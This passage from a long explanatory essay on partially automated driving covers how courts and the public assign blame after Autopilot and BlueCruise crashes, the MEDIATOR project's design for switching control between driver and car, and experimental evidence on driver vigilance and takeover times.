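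Ford made a similar defence in March 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that drivers' overreliance had contributed to two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the company replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". CarPro printed a fuller statement in which Ford called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", though Shepardson mentions an impaired Ford driver in only one of the two crashes.

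Ford's reply and the board's finding can both be true, because drivers can rely too much on a system even when no part of the car fails. NHTSA, the regulator, had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time, so the board's finding does not settle whether the system has defects. At least one of them examines drivers as well as equipment. Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation* quotes its purpose, which includes evaluating drivers' ability to respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

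### How the law divides responsibility

The user of a Level 2 car is legally its driver. Both sides in the Florida case accepted that McGee was in control of the Model S, had to obey all traffic laws, and could have avoided the collision or made it less severe by doing his job as the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* that manufacturers' terms of use add a contractual duty to stay vigilant and ready to take over.

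Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to any such terms. The claims against Tesla relied on product-liability law, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product. A jury can find that a defect and a driver's negligence both contributed, and divide the fault between the manufacturer and the driver.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A design can therefore still be found defective when a driver misused the car, if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. Juries must, however, consider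 the state of technology at the time the manufacturer built the car.

The plaintiffs proposed three design changes. Geofencing would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera would have checked whether McGee was paying attention, and emergency braking would have acted on obstacles outside his lane.

Tesla's defence is strongest on braking. The company says no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash at that speed while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but Tesla says this detection was running to gather data and was not connected to the brakes. Braking for objects beside the road would also have caused false alarms, and perhaps rear-end collisions.

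The defence is weaker on geofencing. Tesla argues that drivers should decide where to use Autopilot. It says that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only General Motors' Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use the system, and that the Cadillac was a different kind of product because it allowed hands-free driving. But according to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and the car already limited cruise control to 45 mph on other roads, so the software could distinguish them in some way. It is less clear that geofencing would have saved anyone, since the plaintiffs' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

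The jury set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the company in July. It also reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability had died in committee in March. An appeals court could reverse the judgment, and a case under another state's law might end differently.

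At Level 3, it is much harder to blame the driver for looking away, because the manufacturer has said this is allowed. A dispute over a Level 3 crash would probably depend on whether the car issued a takeover request and gave the driver enough time to respond. Beckers and colleagues mention that regulatory commissions in the United Kingdom recommended that users of automated vehicles not face regulatory sanctions when something goes wrong. That would protect the user from punishment but would not by itself decide who compensates the victims.

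### Whom the public blames

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make any allowance for automation's effect on a driver's attention. They recruited 250 licensed drivers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The rest had a median age of 25, and 39 percent were women.

Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In all of them, the car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. The stories differ only in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

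- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans, which the researchers classed as a distraction of minutes (though their summary of the story says "a few seconds")

On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. The researchers' regression model gave these main estimates:

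| Effect | Estimate | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction on Robyn's awareness | −30.9 | −34.9 to −25.8 |
| One more point of awareness on ability to take over | +0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Distraction on ability, apart from its effect through awareness | −9.1 | −14.8 to −3.8 |
| Distraction on Robyn's responsibility | +10.2 | 0.3 to 21.5 |
| One more point of ability on Robyn's responsibility | +0.07 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
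| The car's responsibility compared with Robyn's | −65.4 | −80.0 to −50.7 |
| The manufacturer's responsibility compared with Robyn's | −55.6 | −70.4 to −36.2 |

The model codes an attentive Robyn as −1 and a distracted one as +½, so the gap between them is one and a half times the estimate for distraction. Participants thought a distracted Robyn was about 46 points less aware than an attentive one and, with the two effects on ability added together, about 35 points less able to take over. They still blamed Robyn far more than the car or the manufacturer.

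Participants blamed a distracted Robyn more than an attentive one, but how long the distraction lasted and whether Robyn had chosen it made no significant difference. They also did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when they thought Robyn was less able to intervene.

Their written explanations resembled the manufacturers' case. Many said that Robyn was supposed to supervise, had chosen to buy or use the car, or should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible.

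Beckers and colleagues believe responsibility should match ability, and call a mismatch between the two a "culpability gap". A manufacturer could answer that a drunk driver is also less able to avoid a crash, but is no less to blame because the driver chose to drink. That argument seems right if Robyn was reading the news, but wrong if Robyn was daydreaming, because nobody decides to daydream and long supervision makes it more likely.

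It's unclear whether participants would reject this distinction or had not considered it. The researchers did not tell them how automation affects attention, and 201 of the original 250 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car. The Miami jury heard far more about the car's design and assigned a third of the fault to its manufacturer, though it too put most of the blame on the driver.

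### Blame and the next crash

Even if Tesla is right that McGee alone deserves the blame, it is still useful to know what would have stopped him, because other drivers will drop their phones too.

Autopilot locks drivers out when they fail to keep their hands on the wheel. The court order calls each lockout a "strikeout", and McGee had 23 in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded his misuse but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

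McGee was at fault each time, and each time Tesla also had a chance to intervene. If the system had locked him out for a week, he would have been just as much to blame for his earlier behaviour, but he would have had to steer for himself that evening. That might not have helped. Tesla says his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and calls it speculation that a camera would have made him look up. Whether it would have depends on how drivers respond to monitoring, regardless of McGee's fault.

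In the formula for crashes, r is how often the automation fails and p is the chance that the driver misses the failure. Neither depends on who pays for the damage afterwards. Blame can reduce future crashes only if it changes what drivers or manufacturers do.

A serious reason to keep drivers responsible is that if they expected the manufacturer to pay for every crash, some might well take less care, and p would rise. The threat of liability should work best on deliberate choices, such as drinking before a trip or picking up a phone. It can do much less about mind-wandering, which drivers don't choose and may not notice. McGee remained responsible through all 23 strikeouts and was also risking his own life. He might have behaved even worse without the threat of liability, but the threat was clearly not enough.

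Making manufacturers share the cost doesn't remove the driver's responsibility. The jury left two-thirds of the fault with McGee, so a driver who heard about the verdict would still have good reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. Tesla's warning about discouraging safety features deserves some weight, especially if juries punish companies for lacking equipment that no competitor had. But a manufacturer that never has to pay for foreseeable inattention has less reason to prevent it.

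Beckers and colleagues describe a debate about how to respond when drivers fail to supervise automation. Some favor policy, training and more automation. Others would redesign how the driver and car work together, for example through shared control. Someone who thinks McGee was entirely to blame could support either approach.

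## The case that cooperation can be made safe by design

Advocates of redesign accept most of what the critics say about attention, including that people are poor supervisors of reliable machines. But they blame the danger on how engineers have divided the work between driver and automation, and think a better division could make the pair safer.

Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) set out this view in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, which covers Levels 2 to 4. They start from research showing that people perform best under a moderate load. Drivers with too much to do get stressed, and drivers with too little get bored and sleepy. Partial automation causes both problems, because the driver may have almost nothing to do for an hour and then have to take over in a hurry. Van Nes argued in her inaugural lecture at Delft University of Technology that developers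 concentrate too much on what is technically feasible, according to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute where she works. She would start with what people can do and fit the technology to that.

The paper is conceptual and reports no data. It proposes a way to map who is fit to drive, a design for software that acts on that map, and a set of driving modes, and it describes what the interface must achieve.

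### The fitness plane

A driver is fit when alert, attentive and well enough to drive safely at that moment. The automation is fit when its sensors, software and controls are working well and the car is within its operational design domain. Both kinds of fitness change during a trip. The automation can also be partly fit, for example when it can still control the car's speed but can no longer detect the lane markings.

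The Driver/Automation Fitness Plane is a chart with one kind of fitness on each axis. The driver's fitness gets worse towards the right and the automation's gets worse towards the top. Each axis has one mark where performance starts to degrade and another where the driver or the automation is no longer fit to drive. The four corners show who should be in control:

| | Driver fit (left) | Driver unfit (right) |
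|---|---|---|
| **Automation unfit (top)** | The driver drives | Nobody can drive safely, so the car should come to a safe stop |
| **Automation fit (bottom)** | The driver chooses who drives | The automation drives, or offers to |

Van Nes and her co-authors call the bottom left corner the green zone. There, a driver who prefers to drive can keep the automation as a backup. The two can also steer together through shared control.

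Suppose a well-rested driver joins a motorway on a clear morning, in a car that can drive itself in good weather. Both are fit to drive, and the driver hands over to the automation. Forty minutes later the driver is bored and drowsy. The automation can still drive, but the weather data show heavy rain ten minutes ahead. The car should start rousing the driver now, before the rain arrives.

The rain degrades the sensors, and the pair moves up the chart. If the driver has recovered, the pair is at the top left and the driver takes over. If not, it is at the top right and the car has to stop. Once the rain clears, the pair can return to the green zone.

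Rain also makes driving harder, so a driver fit enough for a dry road may not be fit enough for a wet one. Van Nes and colleagues therefore add a third dimension, the driving context, which covers weather, road condition and traffic.

The bottom right corner requires a car that can drive without supervision for a while, which a Level 2 car cannot do. When the driver of a Level 2 car stops paying attention, the pair moves immediately to the top right, even if the car is steering smoothly. Handing control to the automation therefore does not solve the problem of an inattentive driver in most partly automated cars on sale, so the car has to restore the driver's attention or stop.

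### Software that decides who should drive

The second idea is a mediator, software that monitors the driver, the automation and the road. It rates the driver and the automation as sufficient, degraded or insufficient, now and for the stretch of road ahead. It then works out which should be in control, and proposes a switch or guides the driver through one. It extends a 2005 model by the psychologist Ray Fuller, in which drivers make errors when the task demands more than they can do. The mediator also compares the task's demands with what the automation can do.

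The software can also try to improve the driver's fitness to drive. Corrective actions respond to a lapse that has already begun, for example by sounding an alert, vibrating the seat or urging a tired driver to stop for coffee. Preventive actions give an underloaded driver something to do before boredom sets in.

Preventive action would address the critics' complaint more directly, because a corrective alert comes only after the driver has stopped watching, and the automation may fail before then. But preventive action is less developed, and Van Nes and colleagues say that designers have yet to explore it. *HMI Functional Requirements*, by van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2021), considers changing the driver's task to preserve vigilance, and reviews remedies for fatigue that include secondary tasks, in-car media, cooling and lighting. At Level 2, a secondary task meant to keep drivers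 watching the road could instead take their eyes off it.

The mediator also has to balance safety against comfort. If a phone call distracts the driver, an immediate alert is safest, but cutting off the call would annoy them. Van Nes and her co-authors suggest making the alerts gradually more intrusive. This might stop drivers from switching the system off in irritation, but it also leaves the car unsupervised for longer, and the manufacturer would have to decide how much longer is acceptable.

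### Modes defined by what the driver must do

Drivers can't tell from SAE's levels how long they can look away, because the conditions in which a Level 4 car can drive itself might last two minutes or two hours. Van Nes and colleagues propose three modes based on who is responsible and on the "time budget", the time left before the driver has to resume driving.

| Mode | What the driver may do | Notice before driving again |
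|---|---|---|
| Continuous Mediation | Drive, or supervise the car's assistance without a break | None, since the driver is always responsible |
| Driver in Stand-By | Do something else briefly | A few seconds |
| Time to Sleep | Work, watch a film or sleep, perhaps for hours | Enough to return to Stand-By first |

The car would display the time budget continuously so that a change of mode would not surprise the driver. A driver leaving Time to Sleep would always pass through Stand-By, and would have to remain on Stand-By if the automation could not reliably estimate how long it could handle the driving. The aim is to make sudden takeovers rare instead of helping drivers react to them faster.

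That leaves the interface to keep the driver aware of the mode, guide each change of mode, and manage the driver's fitness. Van Nes and her co-authors want designers to consider signals such as light, temperature and the car's movement, as well as beeps and icons.

Continuous Mediation covers both manual driving and Level 2 because the driver is responsible in both. This grouping makes responsibility clear, but it does little for the driver Bainbridge and Norman worried about, who still has to watch a car that almost never fails.

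### What the MEDIATOR project found

Van Nes coordinated MEDIATOR, a European research project that developed these ideas from May 2019 to April 2023. The European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, *Optimiser le potentiel de sécurité de l’automatisation des véhicules*, describes its goal as safe, real-time switching between driver and system. Carmakers and suppliers, including Stellantis and Autoliv, took part alongside universities and research institutes.

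*Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports three tests on public roads. The first two used a right-hand-drive Jeep Renegade with a dummy steering wheel and pedals on the left. The participant sat on the left and used the interface, while a professional driver on the right played the part of the automation. This let the researchers test modes that no car could yet provide. However, the participants had no control over the car, and in Sweden the researchers told them that a person was driving.

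In Italy, 16 people tried the Mediator interface on a 46 km route. They generally liked it, but found the changes of control too slow and some icons confusing. The team revised the design and tested it in Sweden, where 50 people each rode an 82 km route near Linköping twice, once with the full interface and once with a simpler one. Thirteen of them came straight from a night shift.

The Mediator interface showed the time budget, explained why control was changing and warned distracted drivers. The software gave each driver a two-second allowance that ran down while they looked away and refilled when they looked back. It counted them as distracted once the allowance ran out. The simpler interface recorded distraction the same way but gave no warnings.

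| Result | Simpler interface | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of time distracted | 1.12% | 0.67% |
| Median length of the longest distraction | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Prompts needed to leave Stand-By for Continuous Mediation | 21 | 8 |
| Prompts needed to go manual after a sudden failure | 40 | 32 |
| Prompts needed to move up to Stand-By when it became available | 22 | 7 |

Both distraction results were statistically significant, but the improvement was small. Over about seven minutes of town driving, the typical person among the 27 participants was distracted for about three seconds in total with Mediator and five without. Since Mediator added the warnings and the time budget together, the study can't show which of them helped.

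The prompts in the table came from an experimenter in the back seat, who stepped in when participants did not change mode themselves. The full interface helped a lot with planned changes but much less when Continuous Mediation failed just before a roundabout. The report's table numbers the two takeover scenarios inconsistently, but its discussion supports this reading. Even with Mediator, the experimenter stepped in 32 times, with usable records from about 40 people. Participants might have reacted faster in a real car, because nobody else would have been steering.

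Mediator did not improve people's understanding of the modes. When asked which tasks each mode required or allowed, participants did equally well with both interfaces, and they did worse on Stand-By and Time to Sleep than on manual driving. These results do not support van Nes and colleagues' description of the three modes as easy to understand. Fiorentino and colleagues expect understanding to improve with experience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

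The results on fatigue were weaker still. People grew sleepier as the drive went on, at about the same rate with either interface, and their sleepiness ratings did not change significantly after a fatigue warning. An alert at the end of Time to Sleep coincided with a fall of 0.57 points on a nine-point sleepiness scale (0.26 among the night-shift workers and 0.68 among the others). But the ratings had started to fall before the alert, as the car approached the city and traffic grew denser. An experimenter triggered the fatigue warnings by hand, so the study did not test whether software could time them.

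Most participants preferred Mediator when asked to choose, and 71 percent would rather have bought it than the simpler system. Older participants were less keen on it.

The third study used a real Level 2 car with working mediator software. Seven professional test drivers each drove an hour-long route ten times. The software predicted when automation would become available or unavailable, usually to within 20 seconds and always to within about a minute. Drivers found the distraction warnings oversensitive, but one who closed their eyes to test the system got no warning. Drivers were no less distracted in the last four drives, which had the warnings, than in the first four, which did not.

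After the second drive, one driver, who tests safety systems professionally, reported trusting the car to announce when the automation was about to disengage, and said, "So I started using my phone sometimes". The same driver described a display of nine more minutes of assisted driving as a chance to check notifications. That would have been a correct use of the time in Stand-By, but the car was in Continuous Mediation, which required the driver to watch the road throughout. The countdown was supposed to prevent mode confusion, but it seems to have encouraged overreliance in this driver.

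Another driver thought Mediator made no sense in a Level 2 car but might be useful with unsupervised driving. That view is consistent with the gap in the fitness plane.

### Who can answer for what the car does

When control of a car switches between a person and a machine, someone must also be able to answer for the result. Philosophers call this requirement meaningful human control. The idea arose in debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and it is unclear who should answer for it.

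Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to cars in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They use two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018:

- **Tracking**: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Suryana and colleagues interpret these reasons as expectations, such as a driver's expectation that the car will obey traffic rules.
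- **Tracing**: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

The Florida crash shows why tracing needs both understanding and acceptance. If George McGee's testimony was accurate, he accepted responsibility for a system he did not understand. Tesla's engineers understood it much better, but the company placed the responsibility on him.

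Suryana and colleagues looked for failures of both conditions in 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. They found that the cars sometimes failed to meet drivers' expectations because of technical limits, bad weather or poor roads. Responsibility was easier or harder to assign depending on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were and which system they were using. The interviewees came largely from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, so the study shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

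A mediator could help with tracking, because it would adjust the car's behaviour to the driver's abilities and wishes. But people's reasons often conflict. A driver on the phone wants to finish the call and to get home safely, and the mediator has to decide which to act on. *HMI Functional Requirements* devotes a chapter to such conflicts, including disagreements between the mediator's decisions and the driver's preferences.

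Tracing allows the responsible person to be outside the car. A driver asleep in Time to Sleep mode can't answer for a crash, so under this account a person at the manufacturer would have to. That person would need to understand the mediator's decisions as well as the automation's. Van Nes and colleagues expect the mediator to use artificial intelligence to make decisions from uncertain, changing data, which could make those decisions harder to explain.

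### When the mediator is wrong, or nobody is fit

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm stops working. The same question applies to both of a mediator's tasks, judging the driver and judging the automation. The automation may be the harder of the two to assess.

Some losses of fitness are easy to foresee, because a map shows where a motorway ends and a forecast shows rain. The project tested its time budgets against fixed places where the researchers already knew that automation would become available or unavailable, so the good result applies to these predictable cases. Silent failures are harder to foresee. A mediator that relied on the same sensors as the Changan sedan in Jiangxi might well have rated the automation as fit until the car hit the trailer.

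Van Nes and her co-authors reply that the mediator should account for its confidence in each estimate and keep the driver on Stand-By when that confidence is low. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate. They acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to measure and predict both kinds of fitness in real time, and say there is "still a long way to go" before the concept works in daily use.

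An imperfect mediator could still make the pair much safer. The hypothetical car fails once every 100,000 km and its driver misses 1 failure in 50, so the pair crashes once every 5 million km. If every miss comes from a lapse of attention, and the mediator corrects nine lapses in ten before they matter, the driver misses only 1 failure in 500 and the pair crashes once every 50 million km. But if the driver comes to rely on the mediator and lapses ten times as often, the gain disappears. The test driver who picked up the phone shows that such reliance can happen, though a sample of seven people is too small to show how strong the effect would be.

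The other difficulty is that both partners can become unfit at once, and a mediator can't fix this by switching control. The causes may coincide late at night, for example, when a driver is more likely to be sleepy and cameras may work poorly on a wet, dark road.

Van Nes and her co-authors would have the car come to a safe stop, but admit that just stopping is not a satisfactory solution. Stopping safely is itself a driving task, and automation that can no longer detect the road properly may have to stop in a live lane, where other drivers have to avoid it. Van Nes and her colleagues argue that designers should prevent the situation by building in backup systems, predicting when the automation will have difficulty and preparing the driver in time.

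That could work for a bored driver, who may become more alert after a change of task. It is less likely to help a driver who needs sleep. Fiorentino and colleagues cite earlier research which found that only sleep cures sleep-related fatigue, and the warnings they tested did little for the night-shift workers. For such a driver, the car would have to propose a rest stop while the automation could still reach one.

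## Whether drivers can supervise automation and take back control

Most people who use driving automation are awake, sober and fit to drive. The three positions differ on how well such a person can watch the car and take over from it. They therefore also differ on p, the term in the crash formula for the chance of a missed failure.

Researchers can't put ordinary drivers in real danger, so they have to study more dangerous failures under less realistic conditions. In a simulator they can stage a crash at motorway speed, but the driver knows that nobody will get hurt. On a test track, participants drive a real car but face a soft obstacle. On public roads the traffic is real too, but researchers mostly study takeovers in which nothing goes wrong. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, notes that most evidence of drivers responding late or crashing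 after a period of automated driving came from simulators. People may take more risks in a simulator, and they lack some of the visual and motion cues that guide drivers in a real car.

### Watching while the car drives

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested for the vigilance decrement by having people watch the road for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. By the end they detected 30 percent fewer than at the beginning, according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Systems Can Make Driving More Stressful*. Participants also found the task demanding and stressful.

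A 30 percent fall in detections can mean a much larger percentage rise in misses. Suppose a driver detects 90 of 100 hazards at the start of a trip. If detections fall by 30 percent over 40 minutes, the driver detects only 63, so misses rise from 10 to 37 and p, the probability of missing a hazard, nearly quadruples.

Vigilance may decline sooner than Bainbridge's half-hour figure suggests. *Underload on the Road* summarises laboratory work in which performance fell mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levelled off for the next 30 to 90. If driving follows the same pattern, a commuter's vigilance could fall almost as much on a 20-minute motorway trip as on a two-hour one.

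After a follow-up experiment, Greenlee said that drivers have to stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening" (Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019)). That's more than a simulator can show. Participants weren't going anywhere and had no reason to fear a crash, so they may have let their attention slip sooner than they would on a road. A laboratory test could also understate the problem, because it has to present hazards far more often than real driving does.

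The 2018 study also had no comparison group of manual drivers, whose attention might have faded over 40 minutes too. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. So at least part of the delay seems to come from the automation.

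Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, had people do visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they detected a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how many imminent hazards they detected or how fast they pressed the button. A hazard straight ahead seems to attract attention by itself. This supports the manufacturers in the simplest case, when the driver looks up in time and the danger is in plain view. But the participants knew they were there to find hazards, and pressing a button is much easier than choosing between braking and swerving.

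Interviews give some idea of what people do in their own cars. One user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel because of music or a phone call, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another had trouble turning the wheel enough for Autopilot to detect their hands without accidentally switching it off. Such accounts can't show how often this happens, or whether the first driver would have taken the same call in a car without automation.

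Naturalistic studies record people on their everyday trips. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite several that examine how often drivers of Level 2 cars take over on their own initiative, and why. These takeovers slightly support the manufacturers' case, since a driver who had stopped supervising would rarely step in unprompted. However, counting them doesn't show how often drivers should have intervened and didn't. To measure that, researchers have to stage failures themselves.

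### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on supervised automation with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of 76 of those drivers to time each one's actions.

Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, with a hidden safety driver in the back seat. The Volvo followed another car around the track at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble. Then it came over a crest, and the driver could see an obstacle in the lane about 11 seconds ahead, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a parked car. The car in front soon hid the obstacle again, then swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres from the Volvo, which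 left the driver roughly three seconds to respond. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Casner and Hutchins had described almost exactly this situation as one that adaptive cruise control would probably not handle. The drivers in the experiment had heard about it too. Sixteen got written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training, with examples that included objects in the lane. If they looked away for too long or too often, they got a message to watch the road.

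Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

Holding the wheel did not help either:

| | Hit the balloon car | Hit the garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 |

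Drivers who had to hold the wheel didn't steer any earlier than the others. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel at all, and about half never steered. None of them braked. (Hands on the wheel might still help in other failures, for example if the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.)

Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. George McGee said much the same about Autopilot and the parked Tahoe. Of the 46 drivers in the study who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. But the drivers answered after the event, and the outcome may have influenced their answers. Someone who had just steered around a balloon, for instance, had fresh evidence that the car would not do it for them. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only an association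 between trust and crashing.

Drivers may brake late when automation fails because they expect the car to brake. *Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, bases this explanation on a theory that the brain continuously predicts what the senses will report and tries to keep its errors small. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's view. A driver who is steering and braking expects this growth to stay small and acts when it is too fast. A driver who expects the car to brake finds the same growth less alarming, because it should stop at any moment, and so waits a little longer. In an earlier experiment cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, people whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead.

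This is a problem for any remedy based on gaze. A camera tracking the drivers' gaze would have rated almost all of them as attentive in the last two seconds, including the 21 who crashed. Warnings kept their eyes on the road but couldn't alert them that the car had failed to detect the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends mainly on understanding the need to act. They want carmakers either to stop relying on the driver or to build cars that drivers can't mistake for self-driving ones.

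Gaze can still be useful, though. Tivesten and others studied the same drivers over the half hour before the obstacle and found that 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Others who crashed had responded slowly to reminders or stared at the centre of the road more than usual. A driver's behaviour over a whole trip might therefore provide information that a single glance can't. It is unclear how often these signs would raise false alarms, since some drivers with the same habits presumably avoided the obstacle.

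The result also casts doubt on relying on training. Drivers had just learned that they might have to steer around an object in the lane, but after half an hour of good driving by the car, some of them expected that they wouldn't have to. The training that Casner and Hutchins propose also covers attention, so it might work better.

### The steps of a takeover

To take back control, a driver must notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide what to do and do it. Video can show a startled face, a glance or a hand on the wheel. Understanding and deciding are not visible, so researchers can only estimate them from the time between the other steps.

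The table shows the median times in the Volvo experiment, counted back from the moment the car reached the obstacle. The distances are how far a car would travel in those times at 130 km/h, or 36 metres a second. That speed is the limit for BMW's Highway Assistant, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that international rules have allowed some Level 3 systems to reach it since 2022.

| Moment | Low-trust drivers | High-trust drivers |
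|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first comes into view | 11 s (397 m) | 11 s (397 m) |
| Driver shows surprise | 7.3 s (265 m) | 7.6 s (273 m) |
| Car in front starts to leave the lane | 3.5 s (126 m) | 3.5 s (126 m) |
| Obstacle is fully in view | 2.5 s (90 m) | 2.5 s (90 m) |
| Hands reach the wheel, if not already on it | 2.4 s (87 m) | 1.2 s (44 m) |
| Driver starts to steer | 1.9 s (69 m) | 1.1 s (40 m) |

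Both groups took about three and a half seconds to notice the obstacle after it came into view, in which time a car at motorway speed travels about 130 metres. Most of the drivers were already watching the road, so they needed no extra time to look up.

Understanding and deciding are harder to time. The median low-trust driver started steering 5.4 seconds (196 metres) after showing surprise, and the median high-trust driver 6.5 seconds (234 metres) after. But for much of that time the car in front hid the obstacle, so drivers could not yet see anything to steer around. It is fairer to start timing when the obstacle came fully into view. Low-trust drivers then took about 0.6 seconds (21 metres) to start steering, and high-trust drivers about 1.4 seconds (51 metres). These figures are differences between medians and only approximate. The researchers also counted drivers who never steered as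 steering at the moment of impact.

Trusting the car therefore delayed a driver's response by roughly 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 29 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops a car from that speed in about 80 metres, so by the time either group started to steer, braking could no longer have prevented a collision. Swerving might still have prevented one if the next lane was free.

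In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured the takeover manoeuvre in a simulator with 38 drivers, whose average age was 28. Each driver did six takeovers. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed or stopped car in the left lane. Before each takeover, the driver had nothing else to do, held a conversation, or did an auditory memory task. A voice then asked the driver to take control.

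The researchers timed each driver from the first touch of a pedal or turn of the wheel until the hazard was no longer in the way. When drivers had no other task, they took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the stopped car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly.

These figures measure how long the manoeuvres took after the drivers had reacted, so they don't include reaction time. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since slowing down and waiting is a sensible response to a pedestrian. The simulator recorded the controls only once a second, which is too infrequent to show the short delays that determine how most emergencies end.

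The finding that secondary tasks hardly mattered deserves caution too, because both tasks left the driver's eyes and hands free. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, found shorter takeover times when the driver was not holding a device, when the situation was more urgent, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. It found no consistent effect of age.

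Drivers in the simulator rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task, the opposite of what Azimi and colleagues had predicted. The memory task may have kept drivers alert, which would support the view of van Nes and her colleagues that cars should give bored drivers something to do. But the takeovers may only have seemed easier by comparison with memorising sounds.

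### Reacting first, catching up later

At Level 3 the car initiates the takeover, which makes a large difference. When Pipkorn repeated the hidden-obstacle scenario with automation that issued a takeover request beforehand, nobody crashed. According to a presentation by Pipkorn (2021), the requests came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle. At 130 km/h, the car would have been 325 or 650 metres away.

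The drivers at Level 3 had no duty to watch the road, yet they did better than drivers who were supposed to watch it constantly. The supervising drivers had failed to realise that they had to act. The takeover request alerted the Level 3 drivers to this and gave them more time. By the time the obstacle appeared, they were already driving and had no reason to wait for the car to act.

This is good news for Level 3 as long as the car detects the problem, since otherwise it can't request a takeover. Level 3 makes a driver much safer when a warning comes but, judging by the silent failures in the simulator experiment that Merat and Louw described, probably less safe when it doesn't. The safety of Level 3 therefore depends heavily on how rarely the warning fails.

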